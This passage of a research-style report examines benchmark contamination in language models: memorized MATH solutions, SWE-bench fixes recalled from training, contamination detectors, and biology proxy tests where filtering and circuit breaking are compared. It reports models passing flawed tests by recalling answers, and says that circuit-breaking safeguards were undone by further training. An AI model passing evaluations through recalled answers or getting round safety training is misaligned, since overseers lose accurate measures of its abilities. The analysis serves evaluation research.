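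Up to ten copies made little difference to the scores, but around 100 copies raised them nearly to the maximum. That is a lot of text, about 140 million tokens, or roughly 2% of the largest model's training text and a fifth of the smallest one's.

The models had learned only to recite. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell to between 0 and 0.04%, however many copies the models had seen. This is the clearest case of lookup among the language models discussed so far, and it contrasts with the MuSR result. The difference is probably due to what the models could do beforehand. Models this small cannot solve competition problems, so they could score only by reciting. Olmo 3 is about twenty times larger than the largest of them, and it learned from worked solutions by a much stronger model.

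Even a single copy lowered the loss, which here measures how improbable the official solutions are under the model. Schaeffer and colleagues estimated the lowest loss that unlimited training on clean text could reach, and almost all the contaminated models went below it. Contamination can therefore show up in a model's probabilities long before it raises the score.

Further training can weaken the effect. When the researchers continued training on fresh text, the loss on MATH fell for clean models but rose for heavily contaminated ones because the copies became a smaller share of their training data. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) found the same kind of dilution in models with one and eight billion parameters. The models memorized a text less when the same number of copies appeared in a larger training set. They also forgot texts that appeared only early in training.

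Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems lowered the test loss for models trained on fewer than ten copies of the test and raised it for those trained on more. The contaminated models were still learning, since their loss on altered problems usually fell, but they were also forgetting memorized solutions. A model's score may therefore drop after fine-tuning because it relies less on stored answers, even though its ability has improved.

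Scores also depend on *temperature*, a setting that controls how often a model picks a next token other than the most likely one. At temperature 0 it never does. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut scores by a factor of about 2 for models trained on ten copies or fewer, and by a factor of up to 40 for heavily contaminated ones. Accuracy fell most on long solutions. In the largest model trained on 316 copies, it fell by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% on solutions of 400 tokens.

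Small risks of error add up over a long recitation, as they do over a long sum. A model with a 99% chance of reciting each token correctly will recite 100 tokens without error 37% of the time, and 400 tokens only 2% of the time. At temperature 0, however, a model that has seen enough copies becomes more certain as it goes along and can recite very long solutions.

High temperature, which Schaeffer and colleagues compare to a truth serum, is not enough on its own to identify memorized answers, because a model that uses a correct but unreliable method also fails more often at higher temperatures and on longer answers. Rewording the problem distinguishes memorization from an unreliable method better, because a model with a method can still apply it to the new wording.

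If developers know how much contamination raises scores, they could subtract the effect. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026) proposes planting some test items in the training data and using the model's results on them to estimate how much memorization inflates scores on the rest. The method requires the developer's cooperation before training begins.

### Documents with the answer and documents with the method

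Searching for duplicates shows what was in the training data, but not which documents influence a given answer. The direct test would be to remove one document, retrain the model and check whether the answer becomes less likely. Repeating this for each of millions of documents would take too much computation.

*Influence functions* estimate how a training document affects a model's answer without retraining the model. They combine how training on the document changes each of the model's weights with how a change in that weight affects the probability of the answer. Suppose a model has only two weights, and a document pushes the first up by 2 and the second up by 1. The answer's score rises by 3 for each unit increase in the first weight and falls by 1 for each unit increase in the second. The estimated influence is 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5, which is positive, so the document supports the answer.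 The full method also accounts for how strongly the rest of the training data limits each change, which researchers can only approximate in large models.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied this to two models from Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They asked each model 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 simple mathematical ones. They then ranked five million training documents by their influence on each response and searched the top 500 for the answer.

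| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Mathematical questions with the answer in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion parameters | 30% | 0% |

For the mathematical questions, highly ranked documents often showed a method for solving them. For example, code or formulas for finding the slope of a line through two points appeared among the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger one. One document was a JavaScript function that divides y2 − y1 by x2 − x1.

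Documents that influenced answers to one slope question also tended to influence answers to slope questions with different numbers. For factual questions, the influential documents mostly differed from one question to the next. Ruis and colleagues repeated the test with questions that looked like the mathematical ones but needed no reasoning, and the shared influence mostly disappeared. They conclude that the models combine methods from many documents rather than retrieving the answers.

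The five million documents were a small sample of the training data and may not have included the most important ones. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely, partly because the sample contained answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, and the documents with those answers ranked low. But a low rank is weak evidence that the model didn't memorize a very common fact. If thousands of documents contain "7 − 4 = 3", removing one changes almost nothing, even if the model memorized the sum. The slope results are stronger evidence because they rest on documents that ranked high.

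Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) later tested influence functions themselves in *Under the Influence*. They trained one small model on a full training set and another on the same set without any sentences that had a certain property, such as a grammatical construction or a particular fact, to confirm that the model learned the property from those sentences. They then checked whether influence functions ranked those sentences highly. The top-ranked examples were relevant on average, but they did not always have the property. A document can rank high because it shares some other feature with the question.

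Sindlinger and colleagues count the Cohere study, by Ruis and colleagues, among those that did not check for this. Ruis and colleagues did test their method on fine-tuning data, and found that removing the documents it ranked highest lowered accuracy more than removing the same number at random. Their conclusion is plausible for simple mathematics, but the rankings alone do not prove it.

Experiments that control what a model learns support the broader idea. In *Programming by Backprop* (Cook, Sapora and colleagues, 2025), models trained on programs' source code learned to execute them, though less reliably than when the code was in the prompt. *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on invented algorithms in Python could also use them in other programming languages. Because the algorithms were new, the models' earlier training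 data could not have contained versions in those languages.

### A detector for secret training data

Most developers do not publish their training data, so evaluators have to infer contamination from a model's behavior. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test called CoDeC. It measures a model's confidence in the text of a benchmark item (the average probability it gives to each token), first with the item alone and then with another item from the same benchmark in front of it.

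The extra item usually raises the model's confidence on a benchmark it hasn't seen, because it shows what such items look like. If the model has trained on the benchmark, the extra item adds no new information and can lower confidence by disturbing the memorized sequence. The CoDeC score is the percentage of items on which confidence falls, so a fall on 850 of 1,000 items gives a score of 85%.

Zawalski and colleagues at NVIDIA tested CoDeC on models with known training data. CoDeC scored a dataset from the training data higher than an unseen one 99.9% of the time, compared with 76% to 90% for three older methods. Nearly all training datasets scored above 80% and nearly all unseen ones below 60%. The researchers treat scores in between as ambiguous.

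This comparison probably makes detection look easier than it is. The training datasets were mostly broad collections, such as Wikipedia or computer code, while many of the unseen ones were benchmarks whose items all follow one format. An extra item helps more when the format is uniform, whether or not the model has seen the data. A second experiment avoids this problem. When the researchers fine-tuned models on a given dataset, that dataset's score rose above 90% every time. But fine-tuning gives a model concentrated exposure to the dataset, and a benchmark that appeared once or twice in a huge training set would be harder to detect.

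A high CoDeC score does not prove that the benchmark itself was in the training data. Models fine-tuned on some MMLU questions also got high CoDeC scores on MMLU questions they had not seen, and training on cropped or otherwise altered questions raised the score too. CoDeC is therefore useful for detecting soft contamination, but it cannot distinguish a leaked benchmark from legitimate practice on similar material.

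Format and model type can also distort its results. Adding labels such as "Question:" can lower the score of data that the model trained on. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, scored above 99% on every dataset because it tended to end the text and start a conversation. The researchers therefore recommend comparing several models on the same benchmark and looking for outliers.

Zawalski and colleagues suggest that among models with equal benchmark results, the one with the lower CoDeC score should generalize better. This claim goes beyond what CoDeC measures, which is tied to the wording of the test items. When the original format is uncertain, they even advise using only the question text. A model can memorize a question and still work out the answer.

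Contamination is also hard to detect in reasoning models. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten detectors, not including CoDeC, and found that most did little better than guessing when contamination came in the last stage of training. The contaminated models had also become more confident on similar questions they had never seen, so the detectors could no longer tell seen questions from unseen ones. *LaRA* (Gwak, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for traces of contamination in a model's internal values, which requires access to its weights.

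CoDeC needs token probabilities, so evaluators cannot easily use it on a service that returns only text. They can still ask the model behind such a service for material it could reproduce only if it had seen it before, such as the original fix for a software bug.

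## SWE-bench: did the models remember the fixes?

Open-source programmers fix bugs in public, so anyone who builds a benchmark from those bugs has to assume that the fixes are already online. SWE-bench, released in 2023, is one such benchmark. Each task starts with an *issue*, a bug report or request that programmers on one of 12 open-source Python projects later resolved. The model gets the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and has to change the code to resolve the issue. Hidden tests then grade the result. Some fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is resolved. Others already pass and should still pass afterward, to check that the change broke nothing else. The model succeeds only if every test passes.

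The score does not depend on how closely the model's change resembles the *reference fix*, the one the programmers made. A model can therefore pass either by writing its own solution or by reproducing the reference fix from its training data.

In 2024 OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, and kept 500 that seemed clear and fair. This set, SWE-bench Verified, became standard in announcements of new models. It also had a role in safety decisions, since OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking dangerous capabilities and choosing safeguards, includes tracking and forecasting how well models do software engineering on their own. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores.

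### Tests that reject correct fixes

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives the reasons. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the tasks. It picked 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and a second team checked every problem they reported.

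They found material flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of all 138 tasks, the tests require details that the issue never mentions. For example, one task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, but the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, so a working solution that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests check for extra features. One such task describes a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests come from a change that fixed three bugs. The remaining 5.1% had assorted problems.

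The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that were difficult for o3. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. *How good is Mythos?*, a blog post discussed below, infers that 83.6% may be the most a model can score without memory, cheating or luck. That would explain why progress stalled around 80%.

### How a flawed test rewards memory

GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One was to change Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites, so that certain forms could edit existing records without creating new ones. The hidden tests turn this behavior on with a parameter named `edit_only`, but the issue does not require that name.

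A good programmer might write a working solution with a parameter called `allow_new` and still fail, because the tests would call the code with `edit_only` and Python would report an unknown parameter. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 mentioned an `edit_only` parameter "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", which matches Django's release notes. It then used that parameter in its code.

The model recalled one name here and still had to write the feature. On a fair task, knowing that name would have made little difference, but the flawed test rejected equally good solutions that used a different one. A pass on such a task is therefore much stronger evidence of memory than a pass on a fair one, though it is not proof, since a model may sometimes guess a name from the style of the surrounding code.

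The two faults also push the score in opposite directions. Unfair tests understate a model's ability, which could be falsely reassuring in a safety assessment, and remembered fixes overstate it. Both may have a large effect on a score in the middle.

### Drawing out remembered fixes

To look more broadly for memorization, OpenAI had GPT-5 question Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and the chat version of GPT-5.2. For each task, GPT-5 received the issue, the reference fix and the tests. It then had 15 turns to get the model it was questioning to reveal details that model had not been told, and it could change its approach after each answer. One judge model rated how much new information came out, and another checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 had not given the answer away.

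All three models reproduced details of some fixes or issues. OpenAI published one example for each model but did not report how often this happened, and some of the examples are stronger evidence of memorization than others.

Gemini's output is the most convincing evidence that a model remembered a fix. Gemini was given little more than a task number and produced the issue's substance, the corrected pattern for checking usernames and the line numbers of the change. GPT-5.2 was given a task number and part of the issue, which says that Django should not query its database when the username is missing. It produced the right new condition, including a check for a missing password that the excerpt did not mention. But it put the condition too early, before the code that looks for the username under another field name, so its answer is not the exact fix OpenAI says it is. GPT-5.2's version could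 turn away users on sites that identify people by, say, an email field.

Claude quoted a comment and several lines of code word for word from Astropy, an astronomy library. The reference fix deleted those lines, which had been in Astropy's public code until then. The question had also mentioned that the change stopped an automatic conversion. Claude had memorized part of Astropy, but this example doesn't show that it remembered the fix.

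In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how often a newer group of models remembered SWE-bench Verified issues. Human experts revealed each issue piece by piece, without showing the model any code, and noted when it produced correct details they had not yet given. Every model showed signs of recall on more than 65% of the issues, and recalled lines of the fix or details of the tests on more than 18%.

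The lower figure is more informative because the 65% includes cases in which the model only named the right file or function, which a model can often guess. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an earlier study in which models named the right file up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench and up to 53% on code from outside it. The paper also cites a manual check of successful SWE-bench solutions, which found that 32.67% had the answer in the issue text or its comments, where a model could copy it without remembering anything.

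A model that can recall a fix perfectly when questioned may not have relied on that memory during the test. *Cross-Context Verification* proposes having the model solve the same task several times in separate sessions and measuring how much its solutions vary. Near-identical solutions would suggest recall, though some bugs have only one natural fix.

### The same code under other names

Chen and colleagues also tested whether models depend on what they remember. They disguised each project without changing what its code does. They reworded the issue, renamed files and functions, reordered code within files and rewrote the code near the bug. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`. A translation layer converted the model's commands back to the real names, so the original tests could still grade the result.

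| Model | Original project | Disguised project | Average actions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 20 → 33 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11 → 20 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 46 → 100 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite (300 tasks with most signs of recall) | 56.7% | 42.3% | 51 → 92 |

New names caused most of the drop in scores. On their own, they lowered the first three models' scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the issue lowered them by at most 2.0. In the two models that the researchers analyzed, more than 80% of the extra actions went into exploring the project. On one Django task, an agent took 217 actions instead of 37 to reach the same fix.

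These drops are what the formula for altered questions in an earlier section would give if the first three models had stored answers to between 13% and 18% of the tasks. That is close to the share of tasks on which models recalled parts of the fix or tests, but the match may be a coincidence. A model familiar with Django has an advantage on any Django task, so some of the drop may come from losing that advantage rather than from losing stored answers.

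The disguise might also make the tasks harder for any model, even one that had never seen them, because it replaces informative names such as `QuerySet` with misleading ones such as `LedgerSuite`. To check, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model still solved 19 of them (17.27%), the same as without the disguise, but took 8% more actions. This supports their view that familiarity explains the earlier drop. But if the disguise had hurt the model in the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified, it would have lost only four or five of those 19 tasks, so the check could easily miss part of such an effect.

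### The replacement benchmark

When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks and usually requires larger changes. The same questioning method had revealed fewer and milder signs of memorization there, and no model had produced a complete reference fix. Within eight months, the best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3%.

OpenAI then audited the replacement too and withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents that could run the code examined these, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken (27.4% of all tasks). Five engineers also reviewed each of the 286 tasks, and their reviews put the number of broken tasks at 249 (34.1%).

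Some tests were too strict, and some issues left out requirements or pointed toward the wrong behavior. Other tests were too weak and accepted incomplete fixes. Human reviewers chose weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents did so in 4.1%. Because weak tests raise scores, subtracting 30% from 100% doesn't give a fair maximum, and a score of 80.3% isn't by itself evidence of memorization. The audit covered only the suspicious tasks, so it may have missed broken ones among the other 445.

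### Removing the fixes that look memorized

Anthropic kept using both benchmarks and tried to measure how much memorization contributed to the scores. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave only to selected partners because of its hacking ability. The model scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, against 80.8% for the company's previous best, Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, acknowledges some memorization. In one case, the model worked out, built and tested its own solution, then ended with the same helper functions as the reference fix. To find more such cases, Anthropic had a Claude model compare every solution with the reference fix and estimate, from 0 to 1, the probability that Mythos Preview had memorized it. The Claude model looked for signs such as identical code where other approaches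 would have worked. Anthropic told it to ignore similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A simpler program searched for copied comments.

Anthropic removed a task for all the models if any attempt by any of them looked memorized, then recalculated the scores. It repeated this at every possible cutoff for the probability of memorization, because no single probability separates memorized attempts from the rest. At its reference cutoff of 0.7, the filter removed 8% to 15% of each of three benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and a version in several programming languages. Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 narrowed by at most 3.5 points and remained substantial at all cutoffs. Anthropic concluded that memorization does not explain the improvement.

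The company also noticed that the older models' scores fell as it put the flagged tasks back, while Mythos Preview's stayed about the same. It acknowledges that this would happen if Mythos Preview had memorized fixes to some of the harder tasks.

### Could the whole lead be memory?

K. Matthew Dupree objected on the blog Philosophical Hacker that an imperfect detector could produce the same result even if the whole gain came from memory. If the auditor assigned probabilities at random, for example, every cutoff would remove a random selection of tasks, and the lead would stay about the same. Trying many cutoffs therefore shows that the conclusion doesn't depend on the cutoff, but not that the auditor recognizes memorized fixes.

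To demonstrate this, Dupree wrote a simulation called *anthropic-error*, published under the username kmdupr33. It creates 500 imaginary tasks, of which the older model solves about 80%. The newer model also solves about half of the rest, all from memory. Every task gets a random memorization score between 0.05 and 0.9, and those the newer model solves from memory get an extra 0.1 to 0.65, capped at a total of 0.9.

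With these settings and a cutoff of 0.7, the filter would on average catch 68% of the memorized fixes and wrongly remove 24% of the other tasks. The newer model's lead would fall from 10 points to about 4.5. So a lead that comes entirely from memory can survive the filter, as Dupree argued. But the simulated filter removes 28% of all tasks and shrinks the lead by more than half, compared with about a quarter at most in Anthropic's results on SWE-bench Verified. At a cutoff of 0.3, the simulated lead is only about 1 point.

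A less sensitive auditor would match Anthropic's results better, and the published numbers show how much less sensitive it would have to be. The lead of 13.1 points on 500 tasks is about 65 tasks. Suppose that Mythos Preview solved all of these from memory, that the auditor caught a share c of them, and that the filter removed R tasks in total. The remaining lead is

65(1 − c) / (500 − R).

This is at least 9.6 points by Anthropic's figures. If the filter removed 8% of the tasks, 460 remain, and 9.6% of 460 is 44. The auditor must then have missed at least 44 of the 65 memorized fixes and caught at most 21, or about a third. If the filter removed 15%, the auditor caught at most 38%.

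This estimate assumes that the lead on SWE-bench Verified narrowed by 3.5 points, the largest narrowing Anthropic gives across three benchmarks. If it narrowed less, the auditor must have caught even fewer. The 65 is a net figure, so if Opus 4.6 solved some tasks that Mythos Preview failed, Mythos Preview solved more than 65 that Opus 4.6 failed. The estimate also assumes that the two models did equally well on the other tasks the filter removed.

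The lead could also come partly from memory and partly from skill. This table shows the largest share that could come from memory, for auditors of different quality.

| Memorized fixes the auditor catches | If the filter removed 8% of tasks | If it removed 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 33% | 38% |
| 75% | 43% | 50% |
| 50% | 65% | 75% |
| 33% | nearly all | all |

Even if the auditor were perfect, memorization could account for about a third of the lead. Anthropic's milder statement, that memorization is not a primary explanation, is therefore better supported than its conclusion that memorization does not explain the gain at all.

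An auditor that catches only a third of memorized fixes would be a poor one, especially because Anthropic ran Mythos Preview five times on each task and a single flagged attempt was enough to remove the task. If the auditor's chance of catching a memorized fix were independent across attempts, a one-third chance over five attempts would mean only about 8% per attempt. Such a low rate is hard to believe for fixes that a model reproduces in full.

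An auditor could more plausibly miss the kind of memory in the `edit_only` case, where the model remembered one name and wrote the rest itself. Its code might look nothing like the reference fix, and an auditor told to ignore unavoidable similarities could reasonably ignore the name too, because the tests require it. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a newer coding benchmark, has the same limitation in its contamination check. The check found little similarity between models' passing solutions and the reference fixes, which is evidence against word-for-word copying but not against a remembered hint. *SWE Atlas* states that the check does not prove the absence of memorization.

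### The flawed tasks and the private benchmarks

*How good is Mythos?* makes a different argument, which does not depend on the auditor. If OpenAI's engineers were right about the 82 flawed tasks, only 418 of the 500 are fair. Mythos Preview passed 93.9%, or about 469 tasks, so it must have passed at least 51 of the flawed ones. According to the post, this is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account.

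The argument depends on how close to impossible the flawed tasks are. OpenAI described them as extremely difficult or impossible, but older models passed some of them, and a stronger model may be better at guessing what a hidden test requires. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 almost impossible tasks. If Opus 4.6 passed the same number of flawed tasks, Mythos Preview passed at least 20 more. Even if the auditor were perfect, 21 to 25 of the tasks in Mythos Preview's lead could still have been memorized. The two analyses are therefore consistent if roughly a third of the lead came from memory and the rest from skill, though other splits are also possible.

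It looks even less likely that memorization explains the whole lead on SWE-bench Pro. Mythos Preview scored 77.8% there and Opus 4.6 scored 53.4%, a difference of about 178 tasks. By the same calculation, if memorization did explain the whole lead, the auditor could have caught at most 21% to 27% of memorized fixes. But the data here are less reliable. *How good is Mythos?* reports that Anthropic's graph implies a score of 84.8%, not 77.8%. It also estimates from the graph that the auditor's median probability of memorization was 42% on SWE-bench Pro and 35% on SWE-bench Verified, although Pro's designers had chosen its projects to make contamination less likely. Either SWE-bench Pro had leaked more than people thought, or the probabilities are unreliable.

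Anthropic's best reply is that Mythos Preview also improved on internal coding benchmarks that are not in any training data. Memorized answers can't help on those, so a large gain would show real progress even if the auditor missed some memorized answers. But Anthropic's discussion of contamination gives no scores for these benchmarks, so outsiders can't tell whether the gains on them were as large as the public ones. They also can't tell whether the internal tasks resemble material that Anthropic trains on.

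Other public tests suggest that real progress was smaller than the SWE-bench Verified score implies. *How good is Mythos?* fitted trend lines to earlier models' results and found Mythos Preview one to two months ahead of the trend in general ability, three months ahead on SWE-bench Pro and ten months ahead on SWE-bench Verified. Part of the ten-month lead comes from a long plateau in earlier models' scores, which held the trend line down. Still, a model that suddenly passes many flawed tasks would produce the same pattern.

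### Charts, web searches and an olympiad

Anthropic used different methods for three other benchmarks, because their short answers give an auditor too little text to compare. One of them, CharXiv, asks questions about charts from scientific papers. Anthropic found the text of most of the questions and answers in its training data. It then made a *remix* of 100 items, rewriting each to have a different answer but about the same difficulty. For instance, a question about the second-highest line on a chart might become one about the second-lowest. Mythos Preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4 Pro all scored higher on the remix than on the originals.

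This is good evidence that the models can read the charts, but weaker evidence about how many answers they have stored. Mythos Preview scored 86.1% on CharXiv without tools. If it could solve 86% of questions and had stored a fifth of the answers, the remix should lower its score by about 3 points, which is less than the standard error of a score on 100 questions. The higher scores suggest that the remixes may also have been slightly easier than the originals.

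Anthropic could not do the same for MMMU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions with pictures. Many of the pictures were in the training data, but few of the questions could be turned into new versions of similar difficulty. Anthropic decided it could not measure the effect of contamination and left the benchmark out of the card.

BrowseComp tests whether a model can find obscure facts on the web. Mythos Preview scored 86.9% with search tools. When Anthropic removed the tools and the model's separate reasoning stage, it got 24.0% right. Some of those answers followed long written deductions from general knowledge, so Anthropic also counted only responses of up to 5,000 tokens and found 15.1% correct. Anthropic considers this figure a better upper limit on memorization. However, a short correct answer may still come from an educated guess, and a model may recall an answer only after writing for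 a while.

If the model had memorized 15.1% of the answers, and would otherwise have found those by searching as often as it found the rest, memory would have added only about 2 points to its score. But Mythos Preview led Opus 4.6 by only 3.2 points on this benchmark, and without the same test of Opus 4.6, we can't tell how much of that lead comes from better searching.

The cleanest check is a *date-split test*, which uses questions written after the model's training data ends. The 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad took place on March 21 and 22, after Mythos Preview's training data ended. Mythos Preview scored 97.6% and Opus 4.6 scored 42.3%. Three AI models graded the proofs, and each proof received the lowest of their marks. Two of the graders were Anthropic's own models, but the third, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, found no fault in 58 of the 60 solutions. Mythos Preview could not have memorized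 these solutions, so the 55-point difference is strong evidence of better mathematical ability. However, the competition has only six problems, and new problems can resemble old ones closely enough for soft contamination to help. It also doesn't test how the model repairs software.

### The next model, two months later

In June 2026 Anthropic released a stronger model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 is open to the public, and Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, is for selected partners. Mythos 5 scored 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified and 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro. By the same count as before, it must have passed about 60 of the 82 flawed tasks.

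Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026) for these models has no section on contamination. For SWE-bench, it refers readers to the screening in the April card, which covered earlier models. Anthropic wrote in April that SWE-bench Pro had no public leakage of reference fixes, but wrote in June that it had "reduced" leakage. The new CharXiv entry gives no remix score, the BrowseComp entry gives no score without tools, and MMMU-Pro is still missing.

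Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that every published ranking needs an audit trail that includes checks for leakage, the hidden requirements that the tests assume, and a second score on any cleaner set of tasks. The April card nearly meets this standard for memorization, but its figures can't be carried over to a model trained on newer data, so the filter would need to be run again on Mythos 5's own solutions.

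The June card adds a second date-split test, ArXivMath, which takes its problems from recent research papers. Anthropic used the 71 problems from March and April 2026 to avoid overlap with the training data. Mythos 5 scored 78.5%, Mythos Preview 68.7% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 71.5%. With so few problems, Mythos 5's lead could be due to chance, but memorized answers are unlikely to explain it.

However, a date split stops working once newer models are trained on data collected after the test. Mythos 5 scored 99.8% on the same March olympiad at most settings. Two months earlier, the date alone had been enough to rule out contamination, but Anthropic now writes only that the competition came after "almost all" of the training data was collected. The company is confident that there was no contamination.

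## Biological risk tests: knowledge, guessing from the options, and practical skill

Reciting a bug fix from memory doesn't show that a model can program, but in biology recall alone can be a concern, because some facts would help an attacker no matter how the model learned them. A model crosses the first of Anthropic's two risk thresholds for this field if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use *known* biological or chemical weapons. It crosses the second if it could replace the scarce experts needed to develop *new* ones. Good recall of published work might be enough for the first threshold, but the second requires solving problems without published answers.

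### A public test of stand-in knowledge

WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a public multiple-choice test released in March 2024. Its biology part has 1,273 questions with four options each. Experts wrote the questions about harmless facts closely related to dangerous ones, so that researchers could share the test freely. A model that has learned the harmless facts was probably trained on the same literature as one that has learned the dangerous ones.

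This reasoning fails if a model has trained on the test itself, because it would then know the stand-in facts but not necessarily the dangerous ones they stand for. Even without a leak, the test covers only factual knowledge, not skills such as planning an experiment or finding out why one failed. A model can also do well without knowing the facts. Always choosing the longest option gives a score of 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

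That last figure comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study by EleutherAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute. The study tested whether removing dangerous biology from a model's training data keeps the model ignorant of it. To measure that ignorance, the researchers first had to account for correct answers guessed from the options.

### Answering without the question

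O'Brien and colleagues asked three language models to pick the correct answer after seeing only the four options. The models scored 54.7%, 51.4% and 50.1%. All three were right on 405 questions, or 31.8% of the test. Three random guessers would all be right on about 20. If the models' successes were independent, all three would be right on only about 180, so they tended to guess the same questions correctly. The researchers set those 405 questions aside and called the other 868 the robust subset.

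The researchers also made a fill-in version, which gives the model the question without the options. They calculated the probability the model assigns to each of the four answers as a continuation, adjusted for length, and counted the most probable answer as its choice. The model therefore cannot compare the options, and long answers have no built-in advantage. They removed 197 questions that make no sense without options, such as those with "both A and C" as an answer, leaving 1,076.

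They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. One was trained on all the data. For another, a strong filter removed about 8% to 9% of documents, all those containing at least two terms from a list of terms typical of the dangerous literature. A third model had a weaker filter in the last stage of training, where a classifier put back documents that the list had wrongly caught. These are their scores in percent.

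| Questions | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 | 52.8 | 39.9 | 41.2 |
| 405 guessable | 73.3 | 49.1 | 56.8 |
| 868 robust | 43.2 | 34.7 | 33.9 |
| 1,076 fill-in | 36.3 | about 25 | about 25 |

The strong filter lowered the score by 12.9 points on the full test and by 8.5 on the robust subset, a third less. But the unfiltered model also scored lower on the subset, and the strong filter removed just under half of the score above 25% on both sets. On the fill-in version, both filters removed nearly all of the score above 25%. An evaluator could therefore report that filtering removed half of the model's knowledge or almost all of it, depending on the test format.

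Accuracy fell most on the guessable questions, by 24 points with the strong filter. The models' guesses must rest partly on biology, because removing biology documents should have made little difference if they used only tricks such as choosing the longest option. In some of these questions, only one option is a true statement, so a model that knows the subject can pick it without seeing the question. The robust subset therefore leaves out some questions that test real knowledge along with those that can be answered by tricks. The tricks matter too, since the filtered models still got about half of the guessable questions right.

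The fill-in version has the opposite weakness, because it can miss knowledge that a model has. Gemma-3 4B, a small Google model, beat the unfiltered model by 9 points on the robust subset but tied with it at about 36% on the fill-in version. A score at chance level is good evidence that a model knows little, but the model may still know something.

Two further experiments helped separate knowledge from test-taking. In one, the researchers gave the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one nearly 100,000 multiple-choice questions for practice. Both improved by about 2 points on the robust subset, but the 10-point gap between them remained, so unfamiliarity with the format did not cause it. In the other, they trained filtered models on documents full of deliberately false biology. The models' scores often rose, even though false statements should not teach correct facts. O'Brien and colleagues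 suspect that the documents made the models more familiar with biological language, which helped them exploit patterns in the questions.

### Missing knowledge, hidden knowledge and supplied knowledge

A low score can also mean that a model has the knowledge but does not use it. The researchers compared filtering with *circuit breaking*, a method applied after training that disrupts a model's internal values when a dangerous topic comes up. Circuit breaking lowered multiple-choice scores slightly more than filtering did. But after further training on ordinary Wikipedia text, the models with circuit breaking quickly regained their scores. That text was not about dangerous biology, so the knowledge must still have been in their weights. The filtered models' scores did not change, and these models also withstood 10,000 steps of deliberate retraining on relevant papers, far more than earlier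 safeguards had.

Filtering removed facts from the models but left their ability to read a technical passage and find an answer in it. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when they received the abstract with the question.

That ability is still far from practical skill. The questions were meant to be easy for a non-expert with the abstract at hand, so a correct answer shows reading comprehension, not the ability to apply a method in a laboratory. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that someone with a search tool could read the passage without the model's help. Still, a test without documents gives little evidence of what a model with web access can tell a user. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models prevented most of these answers, until the researchers also retrained the models on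 the subject.

### Guessing on other benchmarks

Models can also guess answers from the options alone on benchmarks other than WMDP. Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Question Really Matter?*, gave 17 open models only the options from six other multiple-choice benchmarks. On MMLU, almost all the models kept more than half of their normal score. On HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most plausible continuation of a text, one model scored 74.9% without the text and 89.2% with it. In subjects such as algebra, where the options are all similar numbers, the models did little better than chance.

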